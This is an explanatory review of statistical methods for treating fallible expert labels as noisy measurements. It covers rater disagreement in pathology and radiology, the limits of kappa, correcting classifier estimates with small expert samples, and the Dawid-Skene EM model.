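# Expert labels as noisy measurements: combining fallible human annotation with probabilistic models

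## What an expert label is, and how often experts disagree

Expert labelling is the practice of having specialists sort things into categories for others to use. A radiologist marks an X-ray as normal or abnormal, a pathologist names a tumour from a slide of tissue, and a political scientist codes a country as democratic or undemocratic in a given year. Epidemiologists estimate disease rates from such labels, social scientists run regressions on them, and engineers use them to train and test machine-learning systems. These users usually treat the labels as facts. Since the 1970s, some statisticians have argued for treating them as evidence instead, because experts make mistakes and a model can estimate the pattern of those mistakes.

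### The basic vocabulary

Walter and Irwig (1988) give a typical case in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Three experienced readers independently examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills for pleural thickening, a scarring of the membrane around the lungs. Each X-ray is an *item*, each reader is a *rater*, and the category a rater assigns, here positive or negative, is the *label*. A rater can be any person or machine that labels items.

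The item's *true class* is whether a man's pleura had really thickened, and the *prevalence* is the share of men in whom it had. Nobody observed either. Researchers who need something to treat as correct therefore choose a *reference standard*, also called a gold standard or ground truth. It might be a more invasive test, a panel's verdict or the opinion of the most senior reader. Because the reference standard is chosen by an analyst, it can differ from the true class, which is a fact about the patient. Walter and Irwig cite a survey in which about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined gold standard.

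Describing how well a rater answers a yes-or-no question takes two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the rater labels a truly positive item positive, and *specificity* is the probability that they label a truly negative item negative. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. If one X-ray in ten is positive, a rater who labels every X-ray negative is 90% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

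A *confusion matrix* sets out these probabilities in full, with a row for each true class and a column for each label. Here is the matrix for an imaginary rater with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity who reads 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them truly positive:

| True class | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (100 X-rays) | 80 (80%) | 20 (20%) |
| Negative (900 X-rays) | 90 (10%) | 810 (90%) |

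With more than two categories, the matrix also shows the direction of raters' errors. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), 187 US pathologists sorted skin biopsies into five classes, from harmless moles (class I) to the thicker invasive melanomas (class V). The reference standard was the consensus of three experienced specialists. The pathologists gave 1,342 labels to biopsies that the specialists had put in class II. Of those labels, 25% were class II, 63% were class I, and about 13% were higher. Compared with the panel's consensus, most of the errors on these biopsies were towards a milder diagnosis.

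### What one label is worth

Sensitivity starts from the true class and gives the chance of a label. Anyone who holds a label and wants to know the true class has to reason in the other direction, and Bayes' theorem does the conversion. Write $\pi$ for the prevalence, $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity. Then

$$P(\text{truly positive} \mid \text{labelled positive}) = \frac{\pi \, Se}{\pi \, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.47.$$

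Counting the cases in the table gives the same answer. The rater labels 170 X-rays positive, and 80 of them really are. A rater who is right about 89% of all the X-rays is therefore wrong about more than half of those labelled positive, because negatives are so numerous that a 10% error rate among them produces 90 false alarms, more than the 80 true cases detected. A positive label is still informative, since it raises the probability that an X-ray is truly positive from 10% to 47%. A negative label is much more reliable here, with 810 of the 830 correct, or 98%.

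The result, called a *posterior probability* because it is calculated after seeing the evidence, depends heavily on prevalence. With the same rater, a positive label would be right 89% of the time if half the X-rays were truly positive, but 7% of the time if one in a hundred were.

Elmore and colleagues had to make this correction for their skin biopsies. They had deliberately included many difficult cases, so only 10% were class I, compared with 83% in the records of a large US health plan. After reweighting to the realistic mix, they estimated that a panel of specialists would confirm 83% of all diagnoses. That average comes mostly from the easy cases. The panel would confirm 92% of class I diagnoses but only 26% of those in class II, 35% in class III and 51% in class IV. The pattern is similar for breast biopsies. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting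 Breast Biopsy Slides*, a reference panel would confirm 92.3% of single-slide diagnoses overall, but fewer than four in ten diagnoses of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). It would judge 53.6% of the atypia diagnoses too severe and 8.6% too mild. All these percentages describe agreement with a panel, and they can be read as error rates only if the panel is assumed to be right.

### Four sources of disagreement

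Two raters can disagree on an item's label for different reasons. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four of them, using a scheme adapted from survey research and psychological testing.

Some disagreement comes from random slips, as when a tired reader misses a shadow they would have caught the next morning. Some comes from a reader's stable bias, such as a habit of calling doubtful films positive, or from a gap in training that produces the same mistake every time. Some comes from the item itself, because the film is blurred or the finding is on the border between two categories, and any reader would struggle with it. Some comes from differences of interpretation. One reader may count any visible thickening and another only thickening beyond a certain width, and both may apply their rules correctly.

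Labels alone are often not enough to tell whether an expert is biased or interprets the definitions differently, because either can produce the same labels. In the asbestos study, the second reader labelled 116 men positive, while the first labelled 88 and the third 85. On 59 X-rays, only the second reader saw thickening. Walter and Irwig conclude that this reader was either less accurate than the other two or was following a different diagnostic strategy, despite efforts to standardise the definitions.

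Other kinds of data can help explain why raters disagree. Repeated readings expose slips, since neither a stable bias nor a settled interpretation would make a rater change a label. Discussion can bring out reasons, so in *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology* (Allison, Reisch and colleagues, 2014), three breast pathologists first diagnosed 336 cases separately and then met to discuss the ones they disagreed on. Chew and colleagues use self-review. They analysed a dataset in which four raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, wrote down their reasons, and two months later assessed all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. If a rater rejects a label that he or she gave earlier, it was a mistake by that rater's own judgment. If the rater stands by it against the majority, interpretation is the likelier cause of the disagreement.

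Chew and colleagues modelled each rater's departures from the consensus label in that dataset and found that the odds of departing varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between raters (0.30) or occasions (0.22). Four raters are too few to reliably estimate how much raters differ in general, but the ranking fits what pathologists report about borderline tissue. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes how thirteen specialists in breast pathology reviewed ten biopsies on which a local group had already failed to agree. Surgeons later removed more tissue in all ten cases and found nothing worse. This still did not settle whether the original samples had been atypical, so for some items no later event reveals the true class.

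A raw count of mismatches can also overstate how much experts disagree. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and their answers matched directly on 326 of 500. Another 143 entered the analysis after *adjudication*, in which disagreements are settled by discussion or by another expert. The two answers were interchangeable in 39% of these 143 cases, and the difference had no clinical importance in another 36%. Only 8%, about a dozen cases, involved a clinically significant disagreement.

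### How often experts disagree, with each other and with themselves

Skin pathology offers good evidence on both questions, partly because so much depends on the label. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight board-certified pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience labelled 792 suspected melanomas that doctors at eight German university hospitals had removed. Each pathologist worked alone, using a digital image of the slide and basic facts about the patient, and chose one of four labels: invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole, or something else.

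All eight pathologists gave the same label to 424 of the 792 lesions (53.5%), and at least five agreed on 720. They disagreed most about non-invasive melanoma, in which the cancer cells have not yet grown below the surface layer of the skin, and were unanimous on 10 of 73 cases. One pathologist labelled 4.7% of the slides non-invasive melanoma, while another gave that label to 18.6% of the same slides.

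The remaining 72 lesions had no majority label, so the most experienced of the eight pathologists decided the reference label. That pathologist used the label "invasive melanoma" more often than any of the others. Of the 72 lesions, 37 (about half) were labelled invasive melanoma, compared with a quarter of the whole dataset. We can't tell from the labels whether the pathologist was right about these lesions or whether one person's threshold became the ground truth for the hardest cases.

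To test how often experts agree with themselves, Elmore and colleagues sent 118 of their pathologists the same glass slides again at least eight months after the first reading, in a new random order and without telling them they had seen the slides before. Pathologists chose the same class both times in 67% of 5,112 pairs of readings. They were most consistent at the extremes, repeating 77% of their class I labels and 83% of their class V labels. They repeated only 35% of their class II labels and changed one in ten of them to invasive melanoma.

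Two different pathologists who read the same slide agreed 55% of the time. A pathologist who reread a slide some months later gave the same label about 67% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between experts is inconsistency within each expert, and it is concentrated on items in the middle of the scale. Both rates of agreement would probably be higher in an ordinary clinic, where most biopsies are plainly benign. Haggenmüller and colleagues took lesions consecutively from routine care, so case selection affects their figures less, although all the lesions had already aroused suspicion.

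### Why agreement is not correctness

Researchers usually summarise such results with an agreement statistic, most often Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two raters would reach by chance. If $A$ is the share of items on which they agree and $C$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The first and third readers of the asbestos X-rays agreed on 1,625 of the 1,692 men (96%). But each called only about 5% of the men positive, and two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree on about 90%. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.903)/(1 − 0.903), or 0.59.

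The correction for chance has an awkward consequence, which Walter and Irwig point out: kappa moves with prevalence even when the raters' error rates stay fixed. Suppose two raters both have the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity of the earlier example, and suppose *conditional independence*, meaning that once the true class is known, one rater's error says nothing about the other's. Their expected scores are then:

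| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.9% | 80.9% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 80.6% | 71.8% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 50.5% | 0.49 |

The raters are equally good in every row, but their kappa in the top row makes them look almost useless. Comparing kappa between studies can therefore be misleading. The German panel scored 0.70 on a version of kappa for many raters. The American pathologists averaged 0.57 for agreement with themselves and 0.42 for agreement with one another, but they had five classes and their cases were weighted towards difficult ones, so the gap does not show that the Germans were better diagnosticians.

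A deeper limitation is that the formula for kappa does not include the true class. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. In the extreme case, two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. Milder versions are common. If two raters are each 80% accurate on such a question and err independently, they will both be wrong on 4% of items. If they both struggle with the same hard items, they can both be wrong on as many as 20%, and their agreement rises as a result. Passonneau and Carpenter saw this in a project to mark names in text, where raters tended to overlook the same difficult names. Kappa also cannot identify the better of two raters who disagree, which is a serious gap because the usual practice is to check agreement on a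 sample and then have a single rater label everything else.

Unanimity among experts carries the same risk. In 11 of the German cases, all eight panel members agreed on a diagnosis that contradicted the hospital's. All eight worked without the special tissue stains that can help settle such cases, so they could all have made the same mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent opinions would be.

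Researchers disagree about what to do with such labels. Some keep expert labels as the reference standard because they think well-chosen raters, clear guidelines and adjudication bring them as close to the truth as anyone can get. Others treat the labels as noisy measurements of one true class per item, and use a probabilistic model, classically Dawid and Skene's from 1979, to estimate that class and each rater's errors. A third group thinks that not every item has a single true class. They regard much disagreement as *human label variation*, or differing but defensible judgments that a dataset ought to preserve.

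## The case for keeping expert labels as the reference standard

There are good reasons to think that a carefully produced expert label is a sounder basis for an analysis than a statistical estimate of how experts err. Researchers who hold this view can keep expert labels as their reference standard while accepting that experts make mistakes.

One reason to keep expert labels as the reference standard is that other people can check them. Anyone who doubts a label can go back to the X-ray or the document, read the written rule the rater applied, and argue for a different answer. A posterior probability of 0.83 is harder to contest, because it depends on all the other labels in the dataset and on the modeller's assumptions about errors.

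In many projects the label also defines what researchers want to count. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) draws on the Congressional Bills Project, in which trained raters sorted some 400,000 bills from the US Congress into 20 topics. A bill belongs to a topic such as macroeconomics if it meets the project's definition. No laboratory test could establish that, so raters trained in the definition are the best authority. For subjective tasks, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) defines an item's true label as the one that the chosen adjudication procedure would give it.

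*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) combines several imperfect labels without any reference standard, and acknowledges that this requires assumptions about how the labels go wrong. If those assumptions are false, the results may be wrong. A researcher who relies on expert labels has to defend the labels but doesn't need a theory of their errors.

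### Guidelines, double reading and adjudication

All this assumes high-quality labels, which usually take three steps to produce. The first is to write guidelines. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how far homeless people had progressed towards a housing application, using the notes that outreach workers wrote after each visit. After long conversations with the charity that employed the workers, they settled on an ordered scale that runs from no progress, through discussing plans, signing paperwork and completing an appointment, to a new housing placement. Master's students in social work then used it to label the notes. A shared scale removes many differences of interpretation before labelling begins.

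Having two raters label the same item without seeing each other's answers exposes random slips. If each rater slips on 5% of yes-or-no items, and the slips are unrelated, both will slip on only one item in 400, so nearly all slips will show up as disagreements.

The last step is to adjudicate the disagreements. Chew and Williams describe an arrangement common in systematic reviews, clinical trials and text analysis, in which ordinary raters label every item in a sample and an expert reviews only some of them, because expert time is expensive. Teams can also add each ruling to the guidelines so that later raters treat similar cases alike.

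Adjudicators normally see only the items on which raters disagreed, so an error that both raters made goes uncorrected. The eight German pathologists unanimously contradicted the hospital's diagnosis in 11 cases, and none of those cases would have gone to an adjudicator. Chew and Williams therefore want every item in the sample to have some chance of adjudication, with a higher chance for disputed items. The agreed items that the adjudicator reviews show how often raters agree on a wrong label.

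### How a small expert sample corrects a classifier

Labels made this way are too expensive for a million records. A classifier, a program that assigns labels automatically, can label that many cheaply but makes errors. Design-based estimation combines the two kinds of label. It is named for the sample design, which makes its estimates valid even when the classifier is flawed.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 100,000 records describe a certain event. The procedure is as follows:

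1. The classifier labels all 100,000 records.
2. The researcher draws 1,000 of them at random, and experts label those.
3. For each sampled record, the researcher subtracts the classifier's label from the expert's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.
4. The researcher adds the average difference to the classifier's average over all the records.

If $f_i$ is the classifier's label for record $i$, $Y_i$ the expert's label, $N$ the number of records and $n$ the number in the sample, then

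$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all records}} f_i \; + \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose the classifier flags 30% of all records. In the sample, it flags 31% and the experts flag 24%, so it flags 7 percentage points too many. The estimate for all records is therefore 30 − 7 = 23%.

The formula subtracts one percentage point from the experts' 24% because the classifier flagged 31% of the sample but 30% of the whole collection. This difference suggests that the sample happened to contain a few too many positive-looking records.

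The combination also gives a more precise answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it will contain the true value in 95% of samples:

$$\text{estimate} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of } (Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\text{variance of } f}{N}}.$$

The number of expert labels, $n$, is small, so the first term matters most. It is small when the classifier usually agrees with the experts. Suppose that, by the experts' standard, the classifier wrongly flags 9% of the sampled records and misses another 2%. The three possible analyses then give:

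| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, 100,000 records | 30% | ±0.3 points |
| Experts alone, 1,000 records | 24% | ±2.6 points |
| Both combined | 23% | ±2.0 points |

The estimate in the first row looks the most precise but is the least accurate. The experts would have to label about 1,700 records to match the precision of the third row without a classifier.

### What the two main methods guarantee

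Angelopoulos and colleagues call their method prediction-powered inference. Its formula for a simple average is old, as they point out, and survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator. They extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, and proved that the intervals are valid for any classifier, though a poor one makes them wider.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed for the social sciences, allows some records a higher chance of expert review than others. A researcher might want this when the interesting cases are rare. The requirement is that every record has a known probability of selection, $\pi_i$, and that none of these probabilities is zero. Each record then gets an adjusted value,

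$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - g_i),$$

where $g_i$ is a prediction of the expert's label and $R_i$ is 1 if an expert read the record and 0 if not. If the expert had a 1-in-100 chance of reading a record, any error found there counts 100 times, since it stands in for about 99 similar records that nobody checked. A single adjusted value can be absurd. A record that the classifier flagged and the expert rejected would get 1 − 100 = −99. But the values are right on average, so a researcher can put them into a regression in place of the labels. They are no use to someone who needs to know the correct label of one particular record.

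The correction makes a large difference in practice. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, automatic labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% intervals that contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time. They also tested language-model labels on real datasets. On a misinformation task, the labels were 78% accurate, and intervals based on them alone contained the true share of misinformation in fewer than 1% of trials. Adding 100 expert labels raised this to 96% and gave a typical error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the language model was right only 57% of the time, including its labels barely reduced the error (4.9 against 5.0), but the intervals remained valid.

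Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, test a correction method on data where the right answer is known. They took the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920 and used a simple program to guess each person's gender from their name. The program missed a third of the women. Women's typical income was 51% below men's according to the program's guesses, but 56% below according to the genders recorded in the archive. They then looked up the recorded gender of 326 people chosen at random and used design-based supervised learning to correct the estimate. The corrected gap was 56%, with an interval 36% narrower than the one from those 326 people alone. They recommend the method to historians in particular, because language models tend to interpret old texts using modern meanings, which leads to systematic errors that a specialist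 would catch.

A bad classifier can still reduce precision. In the worked example, one that flagged 31% of records at random would widen the interval to ±3.9 points, so the researcher would do better to ignore it. *PPI++*, a 2023 refinement of prediction-powered inference, addresses this by using the data to choose a weight between 0 and 1 for the classifier. With large samples, the result is never less precise than using the expert labels alone. But the researcher has to estimate the weight too, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can make the result less precise when samples are small. For normally distributed data with $n$ expert labels, the classifier's predictions help only if their correlation with those labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is about 0.10 with 100 expert labels and 0.20 with 27, so most useful classifiers will exceed it.

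### Why the sample has to be random

The correction works because the classifier's errors in the sample resemble its errors everywhere else. Random selection ensures this, apart from chance variation, which the interval accounts for. Suppose instead that the experts labelled whichever records were easiest to read, and that the classifier's rate on those records was only 1 percentage point too high. The estimate would be 29% instead of 23%, and the interval would not reflect this error. Johansen and colleagues warn that such convenience samples invalidate both the correction and its margin of error.

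*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler version of the same mistake, which is to train the classifier on the records later used to correct it. The classifier then looks more accurate on those records than it really is, and the intervals are too narrow. The remedy is to train on one part of the expert sample, measure errors on another, and rotate the parts. The paper also stresses that researchers can rarely detect a violation of the method's assumptions from the data, so they have to know how the sample was selected. This is easy when a research team has the whole collection and can draw the sample itself, but much harder with hospital records, where doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill.

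Random sampling can give some records a higher chance of selection than others. Chae and colleagues developed a rule for allocating a limited number of expert labels across about 40,000 outreach notes. It makes a record more likely to be reviewed when its label is hard to predict and would have a large effect on the final estimate. For the housing outcome, this matched the precision of giving every record an equal chance, with 26–31% fewer expert labels. Their language model needed correcting because it recognised too little progress. Human raters found a milestone, such as a completed appointment, in 4.6% of the notes from 2019, but the model found one in only about 1%. Their main estimate was that more frequent outreach would raise the share of clients whose housing improved from 22.5% to 27.9% (interval 23.0% to 32.8%).

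Chae and colleagues assume that annotation reveals the truth, but they acknowledge that real annotations can be noisy. If the noise averages out to zero, they say, their results still hold with wider intervals. If an item has no single true label, they are estimating an average over the raters' judgments. They do not discuss the possibility that the raters share a bias. The experts also could not read every note. For each client and period, they checked the note that a fine-tuned language model had scored highest, so the reference standard depended partly on a model and could miss progress that the model missed.

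### When noisy labels do little harm in training

So far the aim has been to estimate a quantity such as a share or a wage gap. Many people also collect expert labels to train a classifier, and there is a separate argument for using the labels without correcting them in that case. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2021) shows that wrong labels do no damage under certain conditions.

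Suppose that 70% of X-rays with a particular faint shadow are truly positive, and that a rater labels 70% of them positive at random. Then 42% of these labels will be wrong. But a classifier learns how labels relate to features, and that relationship is the same as it would be with true labels, because 70% of the X-rays with this shadow are labeled positive either way. If the rater matches the true rate of positives in this way for every kind of X-ray, the noisy dataset and the true one have the same statistical distribution, and a classifier trained on either will be equally good on average. In Ahfock and McLachlan's simulated illustration, 24% of the labels were wrong, with most of the errors near the boundary between the two classes.

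Several noisy labels can even be worth more than the truth. A true label reveals only that this X-ray was positive, whereas five positive votes out of seven suggest that it was a borderline case. For $m$ raters, Ahfock and McLachlan find that the votes are worth

$$\frac{m(1+\alpha)}{m+\alpha}$$

times as much as true labels for training a logistic regression, a standard type of classifier. The number $\alpha$ measures how closely the group's voting tracks the real probabilities. They estimated it at about 5.5 for seven clinicians who judged videos of bowel lesions from 76 patients, for whom tissue analysis and expert image inspection had supplied reference labels. Putting that into the formula makes the seven sets of votes worth about 3.6 sets of true labels.

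The conditions are demanding, however. Raters must err only because items are hard, and their votes must match the true probabilities on average. They must be about equally skilled, and their errors on similar items must be unrelated. If raters instead mislabel a fixed share of each class, easy items included, a logistic regression may settle on the wrong answer no matter how much data it gets. Ahfock and McLachlan also point out that their formula can never give a value below 1, so their model rules out cases where noisy labels are worse than true ones, though other researchers have observed such cases. They did show lower error rates on a breast cancer dataset, but they generated the noisy labels from their own model, so the result confirms the algebra without testing whether real raters behave as the model requires.

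The bowel-lesion data offer some direct support, since the clinicians tended to agree more on the clearer cases, but with only 76 patients the evidence is weak. The melanoma panel fits the theory less well. One pathologist diagnosed non-invasive melanoma four times as often as another on the same slides, and so large a difference is hard to explain by slide difficulty alone.

### What happens when the experts are wrong

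If tired experts mislabel 6% of the records sampled for the 23% estimate, with errors split equally between the two directions, the errors cancel on average. The estimate stays centred on the same value, but its interval widens from ±2.0 to about ±2.4 points. More labels would narrow it again.

If the experts apply too strict a threshold, they might flag 24% of the sample when 28% is truly positive. The formula adds the experts' average to the estimate, so it also adds their full four-point error and gives 23% instead of 27%. Labelling more records only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The guarantees of prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning still hold, but they apply to the share of records these experts would flag.

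Errors also cancel less often with yes-or-no labels than you might expect from the phrase "random noise". The imaginary rater from the previous section, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, labels 17% of X-rays positive when only 10% are. False alarms far outnumber misses, even if every error is accidental. This rater's errors would cancel only if exactly a third of the X-rays were positive. In a regression, they would have to cancel within each group being compared.

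Egami and colleagues concede that their method can be sensitive to the accuracy of the reference labels. Chew and Williams offer a partial remedy by applying the same correction twice. In their simulations, two ordinary raters label a random tenth of 50,000 records, and an adjudicator reviews up to a quarter of those. The method uses the adjudicated labels to correct the ordinary raters' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier. The ordinary raters can be biased in any way, or make the same mistakes as each other, without distorting the result. When the ordinary raters' labels were informative, the method cut the typical error by 10–17% compared with the adjudicated labels alone.

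This shifts trust from the raters to the adjudicator. Chew and Williams assume that the adjudicated label is correct, which follows from their definition of the true label. That definition is reasonable for the topic of a bill but not for a melanoma, because the lesion will or will not behave as a cancer whatever the panel decides. They accept that their results apply to such an objective fact only if the procedure captures it, and sampling cannot establish that it does.

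Egami and Shin see the two approaches as complementary. A researcher who has trustworthy labels for a random sample doesn't need to assume anything about the classifier's errors, but must rely on stronger assumptions about errors when such labels are unavailable. The asbestos study had no such labels. A senior radiologist could have adjudicated the films on which the three readers disagreed, but Walter and Irwig would still have had no way to check the radiologist's judgments.

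## Labels as noisy measurements of a hidden truth

Walter and Irwig estimated the three radiologists' error rates from their labels alone, without a reference standard. They treated each man's true class as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a model has to infer. They looked for the prevalence and error rates that made the observed pattern of agreement and disagreement most probable.

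### Two papers on fallible records and fallible tests

Their review drew on two slightly earlier papers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, began with errors in patient records. Two doctors who question the same patient may write down different answers. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers, for questions with any number of possible answers.

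*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) addresses a related problem. Researchers usually judge a new test against a standard test that also makes mistakes. If they assume the standard is perfect, they blame the new test for the standard's errors. For instance, when the standard wrongly flags a healthy person, they count the new test's correct negative result as a missed case.

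Hui and Walter solved this by giving both tests to everyone in two populations with different prevalences. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the six unknowns are two error rates for each test and one prevalence for each population. The results provide three independent proportions from each population, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns.

They applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using data on 555 people from a US school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of true cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In an earlier study of 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. This agreement is encouraging, but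 it covers only missed cases, not false alarms. The method also assumes conditional independence, which Hui and Walter thought reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but which is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests.

### The model

The Dawid-Skene model describes how a table of labels might have come about, in two steps:

1. Each item gets a true class at random, with probabilities equal to the prevalences of the classes.
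2. Each rater finds the row of their own confusion matrix that belongs to the item's true class, and draws a label at random using the probabilities in that row.

In symbols, let $z_i$ be the true class of item $i$ and $y_{ij}$ the label that rater $j$ gives it. Let $\pi_k$ be the prevalence of class $k$, and $\theta_{jkl}$ the probability that rater $j$ gives the label $l$ to an item whose true class is $k$. Then

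$$P(z_i = k) = \pi_k, \qquad P(y_{ij} = l \mid z_i = k) = \theta_{jkl}.$$

For a yes-or-no question, $\theta$ consists of each rater's sensitivity and specificity. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, from the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, applies the same equations to doctors, diagnostic tests and people who classify tweets or campaign advertisements.

The next ingredient is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed labels for given values of $\pi$ and $\theta$. Since the true class of an item is unknown, its labels could have arisen in several ways, one for each class, and the likelihood adds these up. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write it as

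$$P(y \mid \theta, \pi) = \prod_{i} \; \sum_{k} \; \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}.$$

When only reader 2 of three labels a man's X-ray positive, his contribution to the likelihood is the sum of two terms. The first, $\pi(1-Se_1)Se_2(1-Se_3)$, is the probability that his pleura is thickened, reader 2 was right and the other two missed it. The second, $(1-\pi)Sp_1(1-Sp_2)Sp_3$, is the probability that his pleura is not thickened, reader 2 raised a false alarm and the other two were right. Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their labels are independent given the true state. Raters need not label every item, because the product within each term can be taken over whichever labels exist.

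Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior probability that item $i$ belongs to class $k$, which is that class's share of the sum:

$$P(z_i = k \mid y, \theta, \pi) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}.$$

This is the calculation that turned one rater's positive label into a 47% probability earlier, extended to several raters and classes.

### When the model overrules the majority

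Suppose 10% of items are truly positive. Two raters with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity label an item positive. A third, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, labels it negative. A majority vote would make it positive, but

$$P(\text{truly positive}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.1 \;+\; 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.0049}{0.0843} \approx 6\%.$$

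The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. Before anyone looks at the item, the odds that it is positive are 1 to 9. Each positive label from a weaker rater multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, because such a rater is 2.3 times as likely to label a positive item positive as to label a negative one positive. The stronger rater's negative label multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.98, cutting them roughly tenfold.

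Low prevalence accounts for part of the result. Even without the third rater, two positive labels would raise the probability to only 38%. But if half of all items were positive, the probability would be 36%, so the model would still favor the better rater's label.

The model therefore works like a weighted vote in which a rater's weight can depend on their answer. The stronger rater misses one positive item in ten but raises a false alarm on only one negative item in fifty, so their "yes" is more informative than their "no". A "yes" multiplies the odds that the item is positive by 0.9/0.02, or 45, while a "no" divides them by about 10.

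### Estimating the error rates with EM

So far the error rates were given, but in practice analysts know neither the confusion matrices nor the true classes. The problem is circular, because they need the true classes to work out each confusion matrix by counting, and they need the matrices to work out the probable true classes with the formula above.

Dawid and Skene broke the circle with the expectation-maximisation or EM algorithm, which guesses one half of the answer, uses it to estimate the other half, and repeats:

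1. Give each item a starting probability for each class, equal to the share of raters who chose that class.
2. Estimate the prevalences and confusion matrices by counting, with each item divided between the classes in proportion to these probabilities.
3. Use the new estimates to recalculate every item's class probabilities.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

If $T_{ik}$ is the current probability that item $i$ belongs to class $k$, and $I$ is the number of items, the counting in step 2 is

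$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i T_{ik}, \qquad \theta_{jkl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_{ij}=l} T_{ik}}{\sum_i T_{ik}}.$$

The asbestos study is small enough to do by hand, because three readers giving yes-or-no labels can produce only eight patterns. This table shows the probability of true thickening for each pattern at the start, after one round, and with Walter and Irwig's final estimates:

| Who labelled the man positive | Men | Start (vote share) | After one round | Final |
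|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Reader 1 only | 23 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Reader 2 only | 59 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Reader 3 only | 21 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| All three | 34 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the start, the 34 men with three positive labels count as 34 true cases. The 42 men with two positive labels count as two-thirds of a case each, which makes 28, and the 103 men with one count as a third each, which makes 34.3. The total is 96.3 cases among 1,692 men, a prevalence of 5.7%.

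Reader 2's sensitivity is the share of those 96.3 cases that reader 2 labelled positive. The positive labels cover 34 cases from the unanimous group, 15.3 from the 23 men whom reader 2 and one colleague flagged, and 19.7 from the 59 whom reader 2 flagged alone, for a total of 69 cases, or 71.6%. Reader 2 also flagged 47 of the 1,595.7 expected negatives, a false alarm rate of 2.9%. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of 64.7% and a false alarm rate of 1.6% for reader 1, and 63.3% and 1.5% for reader 3.

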